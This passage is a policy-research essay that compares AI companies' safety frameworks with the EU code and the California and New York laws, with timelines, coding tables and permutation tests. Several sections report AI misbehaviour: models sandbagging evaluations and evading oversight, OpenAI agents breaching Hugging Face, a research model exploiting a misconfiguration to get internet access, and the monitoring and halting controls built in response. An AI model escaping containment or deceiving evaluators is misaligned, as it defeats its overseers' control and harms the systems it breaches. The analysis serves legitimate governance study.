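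estimated effect = (change in covered areas) − (change in uncovered areas)

California's law covers two of the four neglected areas and omits the other two, so changes in how specifically a company addresses the covered areas can be compared with changes in the omitted ones. If the company became more specific about everything, the two changes would cancel out. However, nobody has a precise unit for measuring such changes.

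A change that a company made before the first draft of a rule cannot be due to the rule. If the company made the change while drafts were circulating, either the company or the drafters may have followed the other. Changes made after the rule was adopted are the most likely to reflect official influence.

### What the EU code asks for

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter has ten commitments, the first of which is to adopt a safety framework (European Commission, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

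Misalignment scores 3 on the four-step scale. "Loss of control" is one of four risks that every signatory must address, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier its model has not reached. The drafters also define deception to include a model that recognises an evaluation and underperforms. Signatories must try to minimise such deception during testing, so deceptive alignment scores 2.

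Internal deployment also scores 3. The definition of "use" includes the signatory's own use, and a signatory may proceed with that use only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also guard against sabotage and escape by its own models, for instance by running them in sandboxes.

However, the code requires the full risk assessment only before a model goes on the market. Until then, a company may rely on "lighter-touch" evaluations that need not meet the code's testing standards, so staff could use a model for months before anyone tested it thoroughly.

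The code also scores 3 on elicitation, where it touches on all six items that a full standard would settle. Signatories must at least match the skill of likely attackers and the tools that customers will have. Testers should have an adequate computing budget and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. They should look for deliberate underperformance by the model, and the company must add a safety margin for later improvements. The code suggests fine-tuning as one technique. The drafters give no figure for computing power or number of attempts, but they suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

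AI research automation gets the least attention. It is one of 14 capabilities that signatories must consider as possible sources of risk. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model to develop other models, and how they will use AI to improve that model over the next six months. These requirements are concrete, so the score is 2. But signatories provide this information in a report on each model, and none has to set a threshold for research automation. A coder who considered only the framework's contents could give it a 1.

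### What the two state laws ask for

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires developers to publish a framework if they train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

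The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), resolves an ambiguity in the Seoul commitments by defining "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and addressing internal use separately. A company must describe how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally" and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

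These provisions score 3 for internal deployment and 2 for misalignment. Deceptive alignment scores 2 because companies must report a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The framework provisions do not cover research automation and set no standard for elicitation.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's list almost word for word, so the scores are the same. It requires slightly more detail, as a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. New York also allows 72 hours to report most serious incidents, compared with California's 15 days.

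| Matter | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research automation | **2**: report a model's use in developing other models | **0**: no relevant phrase | **0**: no relevant phrase |
| Misalignment | **3**: measurable tiers for "loss of control" | **2**: risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | **2**: same wording |
| Deceptive alignment alone | **2**: minimise "model deception during model evaluations" | **2**: report "deceptive techniques" | **2**: same wording |
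| Internal deployment | **3**: use only if risks are acceptable | **3**: review before extensive use, regular summaries | **3**: same duties |
| Capability elicitation | **3**: match attackers and expected use | **0**: nearest is "assessing thresholds" | **0**: same wording |

All three texts came after companies had begun publishing frameworks. Legislators in both states described such frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established. Some of the agreement between frameworks and rules therefore exists because officials copied the companies.

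### Framework versions and official texts in order

The timeline's earlier version dates come from *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The timeline also includes the dates of later revisions. Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the dates of the EU drafts, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) traces the history of New York's law.

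| Date | Official texts | Company documents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | Anthropic adds a research-automation threshold |
| November and December 2024 | First and second EU drafts | |
| February 2025 | | Google DeepMind version 2.0; xAI's first version |
| March 2025 | Third EU draft | Anthropic splits its research-automation threshold |
| April and May 2025 | | OpenAI version 2 (15 April); Anthropic version 2.2 (14 May) |
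| July 2025 | Final EU code (10 July) | Meta version 1.1 (14 July) |
| August 2025 | AI Act duties begin (2 August) | xAI's revision (20 August) |
| September 2025 | California's law signed (29 September) | Google DeepMind version 3.0 (22 September) |
| December 2025 | New York's law signed (19 December) | |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect (1 January) | |
| February 2026 | | Anthropic version 3.0 |
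| March 2026 | New York's amendment signed (27 March) | |
| April 2026 | | Google DeepMind version 3.1 |
| May 2026 | | OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (28 May) |
| July 2026 | | Anthropic version 3.4 (8 July) |
| August 2026 | EU enforcement begins (2 August) | OpenAI is rewriting its main framework |
| November 2026 | | OpenAI describes internal deployment as a separate stage (18 November) |
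| January 2027 | New York's law takes effect (1 January) | |

Companies have had little time under enforceable rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could not demand information or recall a model until August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026, California's law had been in force for less than a year and New York's had not taken effect.

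In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. That figure combines first versions with revisions and does not show which topics companies added. They also report that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which gave companies a reason to write about deception regardless of what officials did. Bengio also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU code, so the report and the code are not independent views of what frameworks should cover.

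### Topics came first and obligations later

For most of the changes that can be dated, companies took up a topic before officials had settled on a rule.

| Area | Before the first EU draft | While drafts circulated | After adoption of the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research automation | Anthropic adds a threshold | Anthropic splits it; OpenAI revises its framework | Anthropic drops the lower threshold and rewrites the upper one |
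| Misalignment | | Google DeepMind adds deceptive alignment; OpenAI adds research categories | Google DeepMind makes release depend on a stealth threshold; Anthropic adds a sabotage threshold |
| Internal deployment | | OpenAI covers important internal agents | Google DeepMind requires approval for some internal use; Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers internal systems |
| Capability elicitation | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise full elicitation | OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed versions | xAI's revision has no promise; Anthropic drops advance detail |

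Research automation is the clearest case of companies moving first. When METR compared three companies' policies in August 2024, the example thresholds it found already included automated AI research. A US National Security Memorandum of October 2024 directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models, but the instruction covered only the agency's testing, not what companies put in their frameworks.

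Developers' written promises on elicitation have become less specific since the code appeared, although the code covers elicitation in more detail than any earlier official text. Testing practice may differ from this pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' model tests with the code's appendix on elicitation. One entry records "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. None of the frameworks gives a number of attempts, so some of the detail the code calls for is in reports on individual models. Such reports may have included it before the code appeared.

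Internal deployment offers better evidence of influence. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind requires internal approval before "large scale internal deployments" of a model that has reached a research-automation threshold. This version appeared about ten weeks after the final EU code and a week before Newsom signed California's law. The California bill already had a section on assessing internal use when Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) analysed the bill on 26 August. Google DeepMind could therefore have been responding to either text or to neither.

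Anthropic's schedule of one Risk Report every three to six months matches intervals in the new rules, but probably by coincidence, because Anthropic had used both intervals for its evaluations long before. California's default interval for summaries of internal risk is three months, and the EU code generally requires updated reports on a company's most capable models every six months.

### Movement on the areas California covered

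California's law covered misalignment and internal deployment, so if it had an effect, frameworks should have changed most in those areas in 2026. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both strengthened their provisions in those areas that year, through the stealth and sabotage thresholds.

In the two areas the government rules did not cover, Anthropic's policy became less demanding in some respects, while Google DeepMind kept its two research-automation thresholds. Changes in the areas the rules did cover differed from these in the direction that legal influence would produce.

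This result is evidence that the EU code was not the main cause of the revisions. If it had been, promises about elicitation should have become firmer too, because the code also scores 3 on that. California's law may have had more effect on public frameworks because companies have to publish what it requires, while they can send much of what the EU code covers to the regulator in private.

Legal liability could also explain why a company would remove details. Under the California law, a large developer must comply with its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise about testing into a legal duty. New York will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise less. Anthropic's stated reason, however, was that it could not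 say far in advance which tests would be informative.

This comparison is based on two companies' revisions. The two areas California's law covered also become more urgent as models act more independently, so the same pattern could have appeared without the law.

### Google DeepMind and the early EU drafts

Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment to its framework in February 2025, when two drafts of the EU code were public and a third was a month away. Even if both drafts treated loss of control much as the final code does, this timing would not show that the company was following them. Ministers at Seoul had named misalignment nine months earlier, and the company employed researchers who studied it.

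The wording is slight further evidence that Google DeepMind did not take its levels from the EU code. The EU's final definition of loss of control lists many possible sources, including self-replication, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Google DeepMind's levels in version 3.0 cover only situational awareness and stealth, under the heading "instrumental reasoning". The two texts overlap, since the EU code also mentions a model's ability to know when someone is evaluating it. But a company working through an official list would probably have included more of its items, and "instrumental reasoning" is a term from AI safety research.

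The drafts were also an unreliable guide to the final code. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for developers of the riskiest models, compared with ten in the final safety chapter. A company that wanted to comply had good reason to wait for the final version.

The final code requires signatories to define criteria for accepting the risk of loss of control, but Google DeepMind's misalignment levels had no practical consequences until April 2026. The EU may therefore have influenced the original misalignment section, but this is unproven, and the company was slow to bring the section closer to the code.

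Google DeepMind's threshold for "harmful manipulation", also in version 3.0, is a better candidate for EU influence. The code uses the same name for one of its four compulsory risks. Google DeepMind describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, while the code describes the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", including those of high-stakes decision-makers. METR lists manipulation as a covered risk for only one other of the twelve companies, NVIDIA. The shared name and similar description could still have come from earlier research on persuasion, and UK officials had listed manipulation among dangerous capabilities in 2023. But the resemblance is much closer than any in the section on deceptive alignment.

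### Signatories and the companies that stayed out

If the code changed frameworks, its signatories should have revised theirs more than other companies did. Seven of the twelve companies were on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and xAI (which signed only the safety chapter). Meta publicly refused to sign. Magic, Naver, G42 and NVIDIA were not on the list either, but their absence is weaker evidence of refusal, especially for companies with little business in Europe.

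| Frameworks compared in December 2025 | Seven signatories | Five others |
|---|---|---|
| Research-automation threshold | 5 | 1 |
| Misalignment covered | 4 | 1 |
| Promise of full elicitation | 5 | 2 |

Companies that signed the code cover more in every row than those that didn't. But signing cannot explain most of the gap, because many of these provisions are older than the code. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May. Companies that had already written about these dangers probably found the code easier to sign.

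Meta and xAI are a closer comparison because both revised their frameworks within six weeks of the final code. Meta's version still left out misalignment. xAI's version covered it but had no research-automation threshold and did not promise full elicitation. xAI had just signed a chapter of the code with a detailed elicitation standard, so signing evidently did not lead it to put every part of the code into its main framework.

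Meta was always at least partly subject to European rules. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers that reject the code must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act and may face closer scrutiny. A company could conclude that the easiest way to satisfy the Commission was to write something close to the code without signing it.

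State law made the comparison less reliable. Since January 2026, any developer above California's thresholds for computing power and revenue has had to address internal use and models that evade control, regardless of what it signed in Europe. In those two areas, Meta could be cleanly compared with the signatories for less than six months, and the California bill was public throughout that period. New York's amended law will add little because it follows California's closely, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes.

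Research automation and elicitation are better places to look for an effect of signing the EU code. Neither state addresses them in its framework provisions, so if signatories added detail on them in 2026 and Meta did not, the code would be a plausible reason. Anthropic's revisions, however, reduced detail. Small developers could be another comparison group, because California's framework duty does not apply below $500 million in revenue, but they also have fewer staff to revise a policy and less dangerous models.

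### Separate documents for regulators

A company can meet new rules without changing its main framework. OpenAI did so in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, leaving its Preparedness Framework unchanged.

OpenAI's risk tiers for regulators cover the EU code's four compulsory risks, including loss of control, which OpenAI did not grade in its voluntary framework. That match would be hard to explain without the code, since OpenAI had chosen a different list when it was free to choose.

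OpenAI's example shows that official wording can determine what a company writes for officials without changing the structure of its own policy. Anthropic also separated the two in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. It rewrote the voluntary policy two months later, so a company with a separate compliance document may still change its main policy.

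A framework written around the EU code would be easy to recognise. Signatories must estimate when a model will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and include a log explaining every revision. An example framework from METR (2025) marks which of its parts come from the code. It has headings for risk culture, readiness for serious incidents and the events that should prompt a review. Researchers could look for these features in companies' main frameworks, because a company is unlikely to include all of them by chance.

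Counting compliance documents along with voluntary ones might not make companies look much more alike at first. If Microsoft and Amazon added loss of control in documents for the EU, the number of companies covering misalignment would rise from five to seven, but the disagreement share would stay at 0.53. If Cohere and Meta did the same, the share would fall to 0.41.

Some of the evidence will stay out of public view. EU signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, but they may publish summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The California bill that Stanford Law School analysed in August 2025 had a section labelled "Internal use assessment publication", but under the final law companies' summaries of internal risk go to a state office, and California exempts them from its public records law. If these rules led a company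 to change how it handles internal models, outsiders comparing public frameworks would not see the change.

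## Ruling out other causes of the pattern

A company's visible revisions to its framework may have causes other than official texts. The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators lists five things the company's lawyers will consider when they review it: changes in law, new model capabilities, new kinds of safeguard, incidents in the industry and new industry standards.

The frameworks METR compared in December 2025 show the predicted gap. The disagreement share averages 0.23 for the eight prescribed elements and about 0.50 for the four areas where the templates were silent, assuming only three companies have provisions written for internal use. But at least five other causes could have produced some or all of this gap.

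### Officials may have recorded an existing agreement

If officials prescribed what developers already accepted and left out what developers disputed, the frameworks would show the predicted gap even if no company had read either template.

OpenAI's history fits this account. In its statement for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI described a forthcoming Preparedness Framework with "a spectrum of actions to protect against catastrophic outcomes". It published the framework in December 2023. Fourteen months later, OpenAI (2025) reported on its Bletchley and Seoul promises and pointed to that framework, which predated the Seoul text.

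If disagreement among developers fully explained the template's omissions, though, the template should have covered the matters on which they agreed. Of the eight components that METR found in all three detailed policies in August 2024, seven have at least a rough counterpart in the Seoul text. The Seoul text omits the eighth, full elicitation of model capabilities, as well as automated AI research, a concern that the three policies also shared.

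That weakens the explanation but does not rule it out. Google DeepMind published its policy in the same month as the summit, so the drafters may not have had time to use it. They also needed wording that sixteen companies would sign, and the other thirteen may have objected to points on which these three agreed.

Early drafts of the Seoul text, with the companies' comments, would help to show whether the template caused the frameworks to agree. If companies had resisted a request that officials kept, and their frameworks later agreed on it, the template would explain much of that agreement. Agreement on a request that nobody had resisted would be very weak evidence of the template's influence, because the companies might have agreed without it.

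### The science may be less settled in the silent areas

Companies may differ on misalignment because nobody knows how to measure it. If so, their frameworks should also differ on other topics that are hard to measure, even where government templates prescribe an approach, and agree on topics that are easy to measure, even where the templates don't cover them.

The science was poor in nearly every area of risk when companies wrote their first policies. OpenAI called the empirical understanding of catastrophic risk as a whole "nascent" in its Bletchley statement. In a passage that METR reproduces, Anthropic called its evaluations for biological weapons and similar dangers "fundamentally difficult" and acknowledged disagreements about how the harm would occur. Even so, nine of the twelve companies have a biological threshold.

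Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, also show that companies were willing to build policies on methods that researchers considered unfinished. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) described the methods for writing them as early-stage, including for the simplest argument, that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Existing frameworks already relied on that argument implicitly.

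Elicitation is the hardest area for this explanation to account for. Testers have long known that tools, repeated attempts and extra training raise a model's scores, so elicitation probably has the most mature practice of the four areas where the templates were silent. Yet its disagreement share is 0.53, the same as for misalignment.

Research automation doesn't fit this explanation well either. In its regulatory framework, OpenAI calls its risk tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except for risks related to AI self-improvement, which it apparently considers a more settled subject. Yet across the twelve frameworks, companies disagree on research automation at least as much as on misalignment.

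This is only one company's opinion. To test it properly, researchers could ask specialists who had not read the frameworks to rate how well each danger can be measured, then check whether those ratings predict divergence better than the templates' silences do. From the cases above, I would guess that the ratings predict the frameworks' content fairly well but their coverage poorly.

### Copying, METR and the Frontier Model Forum

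Copying between companies would produce the observed gap only if they copied more on matters the government templates prescribed than on those the templates didn't address. Equal copying on both would make the frameworks more alike without creating a gap.

Two organisations make borrowing easy. METR first proposed the idea of a scaling policy, publishes comparisons of company frameworks and advises on how to write them. It has also begun to assess developers from the inside, and according to ITPro it will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has published testing guidance and a brief on the components of a framework. OpenAI names the Forum among the bodies whose feedback it may use to assess risks.

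METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blanks policy for developers whose models are still behind the leaders. A company using it starts with benchmarks that take few resources to run and switches to full testing when its models exceed a score the company has filled in. The draft has bracketed spaces for how the company chose its thresholds and for examples of intolerable risk, the two things requested in the Seoul text.

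The same draft covers matters on which the government templates were silent. It sets a threshold for automated AI research. Before using a model past that threshold internally, the company must publish a plan for alignment techniques to keep pace with capabilities and produce a safety case arguing that the model will not, for example, sabotage safety research. Testers must try as hard as an attacker who had the model's weights, and the company must report on how well it detects scheming.

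The draft links to a paper from December 2024, so its current version is no older than that. If METR had released it in time, companies could have used it to prepare for the Paris summit in February 2025. But if most of them had followed it closely, the twelve frameworks would be much more alike on research automation and internal use than they are. METR's private template therefore seems to have had limited reach, or companies took from it mainly what officials had also requested.

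Signs of borrowing are clearer between individual companies. The highest tier for loss of control in OpenAI's May 2026 framework for regulators describes a model with "nuanced situational awareness and stealth", enough that people watching its behaviour and written reasoning could miss its escape from human control. Eight months earlier, Google DeepMind had defined its misalignment levels by situational awareness and stealth, with a higher level for models that could escape monitoring of their written reasoning. OpenAI's heading matches the EU code, but the description under it looks much more like Google DeepMind's. Both companies could also have drawn on the same research.

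In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the April 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledges such influences in general terms, thanking "external researchers and industry peers" for their contributions.

The best way to separate copying from template influence is to trace distinctive phrases to their first appearance. A phrase shared by several frameworks suggests template influence if it first appeared in an official text, and copying if it came from a rival company. Some phrases will pass from companies to government and back. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives developers an overview of emerging practices in safety frameworks, so a company could pick up a competitor's idea from a government website.

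### Different companies face different risks

Companies' frameworks could differ because their businesses carry different risks. Meta has released the weights of many of its models, Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and NVIDIA is mainly a chip company. A company that does not expect to build a leading model has little reason to write about AI taking over its research, and perhaps little reason to set any capability threshold. Its business would then explain omissions both in areas the government templates prescribed and in areas they did not cover.

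Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA account for most of the gaps in METR's inventory, so they cause some of the disagreement. But if they were responsible for the difference between prescribed and silent areas, removing them should shrink it, and instead it grows from 0.27 to 0.38. Among the other nine companies, the average disagreement share falls from 0.23 to 0.10 for the prescribed elements but only from 0.50 to 0.49 for the silent areas.

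Some details of the frameworks also don't match what a company's products would lead us to expect. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, so developers that release weights have the strongest reason to fine-tune their models before testing them. Yet Meta, which releases weights, is not among the four companies that mention fine-tuning in the elicitation passages METR quotes. xAI and OpenAI both offer general-purpose chatbots built on their own frontier models, but OpenAI has a research-automation threshold and a promise of full elicitation, and xAI has neither.

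Twelve frameworks are too few to control for type of business by comparing similar companies. Separating open-model developers, business suppliers and chip companies leaves some groups with a single company. Following one company's framework through several revisions avoids this problem, as long as the company's business stays the same.

### Incidents and the Hugging Face breach

A serious incident can make a company rewrite its rules whether or not officials have asked it to. Such revisions should come soon after the incident and address the weakness it exposed. When a model escapes from a test, the weakness is in how the company contains and monitors its own models, so these incidents should mainly affect the areas the government templates did not cover. They could increase divergence at first, because that company changes its policy before its competitors do.

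The best example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. This happened seven months after METR's count, so it cannot have caused the pattern in those figures. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, citing the breach and, separately, early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin's article links the rewrite to the breach in its headline and to Astra in its summary. OpenAI denied that the changes were only a response to the breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

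Some of the measures have a more definite cause. The breach prompted OpenAI to immediately stop running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, which prompted it to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not just in reinforcement learning and evaluations. OpenAI attributed neither measure to a new official text.

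OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. In the most serious cases, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Adding a paragraph to a framework takes almost no effort by comparison, which is one reason to give changes in practice more weight than changes in wording.

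OpenAI has published a good deal since August, including its September guidelines on safety cases and its November account of internal deployment. On 29 October it reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* links the revision to the scrutiny that followed the breach.

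None of these documents is a new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October and rated it Critical for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explained that rating using the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI was still using the same levels in mid-November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. Three months after the announcement, the breach had changed OpenAI's practice and several of its other documents, but apparently not the framework, which is the text researchers would count.

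The content of the new safeguards also suggests that incidents prompted them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now trains research models without live internet access, and that its systems automatically pause the work if a model gets online. A control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. These measures address what went wrong in July and again on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI responded to the September incident by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A company working from the EU code would more likely have written about risk tiers and acceptance criteria.

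The effects of incidents and official texts cannot always be separated. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors followed the breach, but the company also said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the breach as a reason for stronger standards across the industry and urged governments to require them. If a government follows that advice and other companies then revise their frameworks, anyone comparing dates will credit the new rule with changes that began with the incident.

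Microsoft or Amazon would be a more informative comparison than Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Anthropic has disclosed that its own models breached real systems during evaluations. It and Google DeepMind had also strengthened their provisions on misalignment before July, so OpenAI's breach cannot explain those revisions. If Microsoft or Amazon added rules on internal use soon after that breach, without a similar incident or a new legal duty of its own, OpenAI's experience would be the most likely reason.

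### How little nine matters can prove

The pattern could also be due to chance. A permutation test estimates how often a gap this large would appear if the labels "prescribed" and "silent" were unrelated to divergence.

Take one prescribed element from each of five Seoul paragraphs: timing of evaluations, capability thresholds, security of model weights, halting and accountability. Add the four silent areas and write down the disagreement share for all nine. Then assign the label "silent" to every possible set of four, and each time calculate the average share of those four minus the average of the other five. The number of ways to do this is

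9! / (4! × 5!) = 126

The one-sided p-value is the proportion of these 126 labellings that give a gap at least as large as the real one. The real labelling is one of the 126, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. The data would reach that minimum only if all four silent areas had higher shares than the other five.

The result depends on how the halting promise is judged and how many companies cover internal use. Eleven companies meet the promise if a framework needs a condition for either development or deployment, and six do if it needs conditions for both. At least three companies cover internal use, but the total could be higher.

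| How to count halting | Three companies cover internal use | All twelve do |
|---|---|---|
| Either condition is enough | 3/126 = 0.02 | 21/126 = 0.17 |
| Both conditions are necessary | 13/126 = 0.10 | 39/126 = 0.31 |

Only the top left result is below 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. A stricter reading of one sentence in the Seoul text is enough to change that result to 0.10.

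These p-values also assume that someone chose the nine matters before reading any frameworks, and nobody did. METR's inventory, as a list of common elements, favours low disagreement on the prescribed side. The neglected areas attracted attention partly because critics had already noticed that companies treated them differently or ignored them. If a researcher tried ten unrelated lists of matters and reported the best result, the chance of reaching 0.008 at least once by luck would be

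1 − (125/126)¹⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about ten times the reported figure. Real lists would overlap, so the exact number would differ, but the p-value would still be too low. Researchers could avoid this by publishing their list of matters and coding rules before companies release their next revisions.

Even with a fair list, the labels would not be random, because officials chose what to prescribe. A low p-value would make chance an unlikely explanation, but it would not rule out any of the five other causes.

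### Why twelve frameworks are not twelve observations

The twelve frameworks form 66 pairs, but these are not independent data points because each framework appears in eleven of them. If Cohere added a capability threshold, all eleven of its pairs would change.

Borrowing between companies reduces the evidence further. Six companies have a research-automation threshold. If, hypothetically, Microsoft and Amazon had adapted theirs from Anthropic's, the six thresholds would represent only four independent decisions, and the twelve frameworks only ten. The disagreement share would barely change, from 0.55 to 0.53, so readers couldn't tell from it that there were fewer independent decisions.

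Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If every pair of observations has the same correlation ρ, then n observations tell us about as much about an average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With twelve frameworks and a modest correlation of 0.2, the result is 12/3.2, or just under four. Nobody has measured the correlation between safety frameworks, and it is probably higher among companies that share advisers than between, say, Anthropic and Naver.

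The nine matters overlap as well. Cohere and NVIDIA both lack capability thresholds, a condition for halting deployment and a schedule for evaluations, and these three gaps are probably linked. A company that sets no threshold has less to test for and no obvious point at which to stop. The permutation test treats the three as separate matters, so it overstates the evidence.

Unanimity is the most misleading case because independent responses and copying would produce the same count. All twelve frameworks cover accountability. Each company could have responded to the Seoul text, but it could equally be that Anthropic wrote such a section in 2023 and the other eleven copied it directly or from one another. Only drafts, dates and distinctive wording could show which happened.
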